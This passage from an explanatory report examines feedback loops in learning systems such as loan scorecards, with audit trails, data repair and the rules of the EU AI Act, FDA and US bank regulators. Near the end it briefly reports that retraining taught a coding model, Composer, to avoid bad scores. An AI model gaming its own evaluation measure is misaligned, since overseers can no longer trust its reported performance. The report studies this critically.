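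If the operator no longer has the training data, it can try the method that Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025), in *Subtract the Corruption*, propose. The operator collects a small set of examples with the same kind of fault and briefly trains the model on them, which strengthens the fault. If w stands for the model's original parameters and w′ for the parameters after this extra training, the repaired model is

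w − α(w′ − w),

where α controls the size of the correction. The method requires the operator to know what kind of fault it is looking for, and an audit trail can supply that.

### What no repair reverses

Even a perfect version 44 wouldn't undo the 600 wrongful refusals. The lender can use the trail to find the applicants and offer them a new decision, but some will have taken more expensive loans elsewhere, and others may never apply again.

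The refusals also leave gaps in later training data, because the 600 applicants have no repayment outcomes. The records of loans made between 5 and 19 March will look correct in every field, although the lender used contaminated scorecards to select the borrowers.

Performativity makes this worse. If version 43 overstated a borrower's risk and the resulting higher interest rate led her to default, the default really happened, so correcting the labels from the faulty feed won't remove it. A later scorecard trained on that default could rate similar borrowers as risky. The lender can find such cases only if it can trace each outcome to the version that made the original decision, and it may have to exclude the loans from that period or analyse them separately.

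### Cost, retention and privacy

The amount of computing an audit trail needs depends on how much a system has to record before it acts. Nian and colleagues report that their tool, which checks each of an agent's actions and writes a signed, chained record, added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. In Shaw's system, saving the entry took about 45% of the server's time per decision at low load. One customer's chain could handle about 58 decisions a second on a laptop, or 5 million a day. That is far more than the lender needs but could be too little for a busy news site.

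Storage isn't a serious obstacle for the lender either. If it keeps 2,409 features per application, as Monedo did, and each takes 8 bytes, a year of 365,000 applications takes up about 7 gigabytes. Systems with many more decisions can produce millions of log entries that nobody has time to read, so Ojewale and colleagues want software that summarises them and flags anomalies.

The lender should keep its logs for as long as the decisions they record can influence a policy. A loan granted in March 2026 enters the training data in March 2027. If it stays there for three years, an investigator in 2030 may still need to know which scorecard approved it. The lender should also consider its legal logging duties when it sets this period.

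Keeping records for a long time conflicts with people's privacy and with requests to delete data. One solution is to keep personal data in a separate store and put only hashes of it in the chain. The lender can then delete an application without breaking the chain. But a plain hash of a simple value isn't private, because anyone can compute the hashes of "repaid" and "default" and see which matches. The lender should therefore combine each value with a random number before hashing it, and delete that number along with the data. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) instead encrypts the contents of the log by default and lets the operator disclose individual events to an auditor.

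Deletion still limits later repairs, because the lender can't find out whether an applicant whose data are gone was one of the 600. Ojewale and colleagues recommend storing metadata instead of raw text where possible and logging who has read the trail, since detailed records of approvals and corrections could also be used to monitor employees.

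## What do laws and regulators require of systems that keep learning?

So far, the lender has been free to choose its own records, eligibility criteria and update gates. Three sets of official rules are relevant to these choices. The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for the data and design of high-risk systems. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise changes to medical software before the manufacturer makes them. US bank regulators publish guidance on how banks should manage their models.

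### What the AI Act requires

Most of the duties in the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, concern high-risk systems. These include systems for listed uses, such as credit scoring and recruitment, and AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The duties fall mainly on the provider, the organisation that develops a system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name, so a lender that builds its own scorecard is a provider.

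Six articles of the AI Act matter most for adaptive policies. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows how a July 2026 amendment affected them.

| Article | What the provider must do | What the 2026 amendment changed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | examine the origin, labelling, biases and gaps of its data | moved the rules on sensitive personal data to a new Article 4a |
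| 12 | build the system so that it logs events automatically | nothing |
| 15(4) | reduce harmful feedback loops | nothing |
| 19 | keep the logs for at least six months | nothing |
| 43(4) | reassess the system after a substantial modification | nothing |
| 72 | monitor the system after release, following a plan | replaced a planned binding template with guidance and a voluntary one |

Article 15(4) explicitly covers feedback loops in systems that continue to learn after release. The provider must eliminate the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations", or reduce it as far as possible, and mitigate any loops that remain. For example, the lender's system could unjustifiably refuse an applicant, who would then be missing from a later training set.

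The article doesn't define bias or set a limit on it. It also may not cover slow feedback loops. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page, which reproduces one of the Act's explanatory notes, describes continued learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". That might exclude a scorecard that staff refit by hand once a year, although it learns from its own decisions in the same way.

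Article 10 fits the lender's problem better. It requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. A set of approved applicants doesn't represent everyone who applies, and a test set drawn at random from them doesn't either. The provider must also state its assumptions about what the data measure. A hospital's supplier would have to consider whether "no deterioration" in a record means the patient was never in danger or that treatment worked.

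The new Article 4a makes it easier to check for such faults. Providers of high-risk systems could already use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias under strict conditions. The amendment extends this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI systems, especially where outputs influence later inputs, but it doesn't oblige them to check.

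The logging rules give the provider more discretion. Article 12 requires logs that help identify risks and substantial modifications and support monitoring. It lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, so a lender could comply without recording its action probabilities. Article 19 requires the provider to keep logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. If the lender judges loans after twelve months but keeps logs for only six, it will delete the record of each decision before it learns the outcome. Regulated financial institutions keep these logs as part of the records that financial law requires, so their retention period may differ.

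Article 72 of the AI Act requires the provider to collect and review experience from the system's use to find out whether the system needs correcting. Recital 155 describes this monitoring as key to addressing risks from systems that continue to learn.

### Changes fixed in advance

A provider must assess a high-risk system before release and again after a substantial modification. A change is substantial if the provider didn't foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Article 43(4), reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 43* page, makes an explicit exception for systems that continue to learn. Changes to such a system and its performance aren't substantial if the provider fixed them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

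| The lender's change | New assessment? |
|---|---|
| It refits the scorecard every month, as its first assessment described | no |
| It adds an unplanned data source that makes the scorecard less accurate for some groups | yes, because the change affects compliance |
| It starts using the scorecard to screen tenants | yes, because the purpose has changed |

The exemption depends on whether the provider planned a change, not on whether the change is an improvement. A careful lender would also declare limits on performance, such as a log loss below 0.7. But the scorecard that refused nine in ten good customers would have stayed well within that limit on the lender's own records, and the lender could have regarded every update as planned.

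Under Article 43(2), providers assess their own systems for most of the listed uses, so no outside body would check this reasoning before release. Some biometric systems and many regulated products need an independent assessor. The 2026 amendment introduced codes for these assessors' areas of expertise, including one for systems that learn from their environment.

CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank paper from a project that had support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, points out that providers can reduce the number of later changes that require a new assessment by defining the first one broadly. It also describes cases that are hard to classify, such as a company's personnel department retraining a recruitment system on the latest twelve months of applications, which may shift the system's performance across demographic groups. If this counts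 as a substantial modification, the company can become the system's new provider and take on a provider's duties.

In another case, a hospital uses one system to estimate each patient's risk before surgery and a second that uses this estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward afterwards. The first system's supplier recalibrates it under a plan declared in advance, making it more accurate for elderly patients. But the alarm system's thresholds suited the old risk scores, so its performance may get worse even though nobody has changed it. Neither system by itself has undergone a substantial modification, and the change would pass an update gate that tested only the first system.

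### Later dates and unfinished standards

These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's July 2026 amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), delayed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for the listed uses. For AI in regulated products, they start on 2 August 2028.

The amendment could also weaken the duties for some products without rewording them. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where other product laws already give equal or better protection. It may then limit several of the Act's requirements for those products, including those in Articles 10, 12, 15 and 19, as long as overall protection doesn't fall.

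Systems already on the market at the start date are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, treats such a change as a substantial modification. But the definition of that term depends on which changes were planned in the first assessment, and an older system has had no such assessment under the Act. So it is unclear whether a scorecard released in November 2027 could keep retraining for years without meeting Article 15(4).

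Technical standards are supposed to make the duties more precise. Once the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. In July 2026, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a status sheet from Luxembourg, listed a published standard on quality management. The European standards on logging, dataset quality and bias were still in development.

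The logging draft, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, went out for comment in May 2026, with publication planned for May 2027. It defines traceability as being able to determine from the logs whether a system worked in line with the version placed on the market and within its intended purpose. A scorecard that changes every month therefore needs a log that identifies the version behind each decision. The draft also treats changes in accuracy and data quality as events that a system can log. If a possible harm is irreversible, the provider must keep logs long enough to identify and attribute the harm, which could be far longer than six months.

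*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that a related international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft by June 2026. To speed up the European work, CEN and CENELEC decided that a draft with a positive result at the comment stage could skip the final vote. They will deal with any comments in the next version (*Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). A first edition could therefore be published with known faults.

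### Medical devices: authorising a change before it exists

US manufacturers have a more specific way to plan updates. As Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) explains, a manufacturer can include a change control plan in its application to market a device. If FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can later make the planned changes without a new application. The current guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025). It gives recommendations, so it can't show how many authorised devices have such plans or whether any of those devices learn continuously.

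A plan has three parts. Suppose a company sells a model that warns hospitals when a patient is likely to deteriorate, and it wants to retrain the model on data from new hospitals. Its plan could look like this:

| Part of the plan | What the company might write |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | once a year, retrain on records from newly added hospitals, with the same inputs and purpose |
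| Modification protocol | test both versions on the same later patients, release the new one only if it catches more deteriorations without more false alarms, and keep the old one ready |
| Impact assessment | expected benefit: fewer missed cases in small hospitals; main risk: more missed cases in other groups; control: separate results for each group |

The protocol sets the conditions an update must meet before release. The company fixes these conditions before it sees any results, and a regulator approves them. The plan wouldn't cover adding a new blood test as an input.

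The gate can be no more reliable than its test data. Suppose the test records include 200 patients who would have deteriorated without treatment. The current version flagged 160 of them, and prompt treatment prevented deterioration in 80 of those, all with a similar pattern of symptoms, so the records show only 120 deteriorations. The retrained model learns to treat this pattern as harmless and stops flagging it, but it catches 10 of the 40 patients the current version missed.

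| | Current version | Retrained version |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged among the 120 recorded deteriorations | 80 | 90 |
| Measured sensitivity | 67% | 75% |
| Flagged among the 200 patients who needed treatment | 160 | 90 |
| True sensitivity | 80% | 45% |

The company could follow its plan exactly and release the worse model. To prevent this, the protocol could require testing on records from hospitals that don't use the warnings, or a trial that compares patients' outcomes under the two versions. The three-part structure allows either test, but the company has to propose it or the FDA has to ask for it.

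### Banks: guidance without enforceable standards

The main US guidance on banks' models used to be SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued in 2011. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, replaced it. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit scoring models, according to its *Model Risk Management* (2026).

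Like SR 11-7, the new guidance covers outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring. In outcomes analysis, a bank compares a model's outputs with what happened. If a scorecard predicts that 5% of borrowers will default and 8% do, the bank should ask why and consider adjusting or rebuilding it. In ongoing monitoring, the bank checks whether the model still performs as expected when products, customers or markets change.

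The guidance also recommends "effective challenge", which means critical review by experts who are independent enough to be objective and influential enough to get a model changed. It advises banks to consider how models depend on one another and on shared data. That advice would apply to a bank where a change to one model affects another, as in CERRE's hospital example.

The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and regulators won't criticize a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or to unsafe practices. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets.

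SR 26-2 also excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving", so a bank must rely on its general risk controls for a lending agent that learns from its own memory. The agencies planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI. The consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described that request as planned in July.

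### Which failures would the rules catch?

The AI Act mainly regulates the system's data and design, an FDA plan covers changes to the system, and the bank guidance covers the institution using it. Each approach can catch some of the failures that arise when a policy learns from its own outcomes, but a policy with such failures could still pass if its paperwork is complete.

| Failure | Rule most likely to catch it | How it could still pass |
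|---|---|---|
| Selective observation | the AI Act's requirement for representative data | the lender compares its training data with approved applicants only |
| Performativity | an FDA protocol that includes a trial or unaffected test records | the predictions match outcomes that they helped to cause |
| Self-admission | the AI Act's rules on data origin and labelling | the lender documents that its scorecard wrote the labels, then trains on them |
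| Influence over the score | independent challenge within a bank | the reviewers check the score but not how the policy obtained it |

Outcomes analysis is weak at detecting selective observation because refused applicants have no outcomes to analyse. It can also miss performativity, because self-fulfilling predictions match the outcomes and the bank sees no deviation to investigate.

The AI Act's rule on feedback loops also does little about harmful models that are never retrained after release, such as the one that guided radiotherapy. Monitoring under Article 72 could reveal such harm, but only if the hospital compared survival before and after deployment instead of relying on the AUC.

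Self-admission is the easiest of the four to find in good records, because the origin of each label shows whether it depends on the model. But Article 10, which requires suitable data practices, doesn't expressly forbid a model's own labels. An assessor would have to argue that such labels make the data unrepresentative or prone to error. In the FDA example, the company could avoid the problem by committing to labels from clinicians who haven't seen the model's predictions.

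The clearest cases of a policy influencing its own score mostly fall outside these rules. Composer, Cursor's coding model, isn't a medical device or a bank's model. Under the AI Act, learning from users doesn't by itself make a coding assistant or general chatbot high-risk, and neither does the kind of frequent retraining that taught Composer to avoid bad scores. CERRE notes that a new purpose can make a system high-risk, as when a company builds a recruitment tool on a general model.

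Even where the rules apply, they depend on someone questioning the measure. The AI Act requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and thresholds defined in advance. This stops a lender from choosing a flattering measure after seeing the results, but a collections program could still delay defaults past the twelve-month deadline that the lender chose in advance.

### Too vague or too heavy?

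CERRE's main concern is that companies need clearer guidance on when a modification creates new duties, especially for general-purpose systems, which have no first assessment to compare a change with. It also warns against setting the threshold very low. If using a chatbot to summarise job applications were enough to make an employer a provider, many ordinary users would take on duties meant for developers.

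Others consider the duties too heavy. The European Union acknowledges in the recitals of its 2026 amendment that late standards and slow preparation by national authorities made compliance more burdensome than expected. It responded by setting later dates, simplifying documentation for smaller companies and allowing more flexible monitoring plans. The US bank regulators likewise chose guidance that each bank can adapt to its size and risks.

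Both complaints are partly about vague wording. When a rule requires a provider to reduce bias "as far as possible" without specifying a test, a cautious company may document everything, while a less cautious one can declare its usual test sufficient. Later deadlines give both companies more time but don't clarify Article 15(4). The Commission's planned guidelines and the missing standards could clarify it.

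A more precise rule could also be expensive. Requiring every lender to test its updates on randomly approved applicants would expose selective observation far better than another description of the training data, but many of the loans would probably go bad, as Monedo's did. A small lender might not be able to afford a large enough sample, and some borrowers would be left with debts they couldn't repay.
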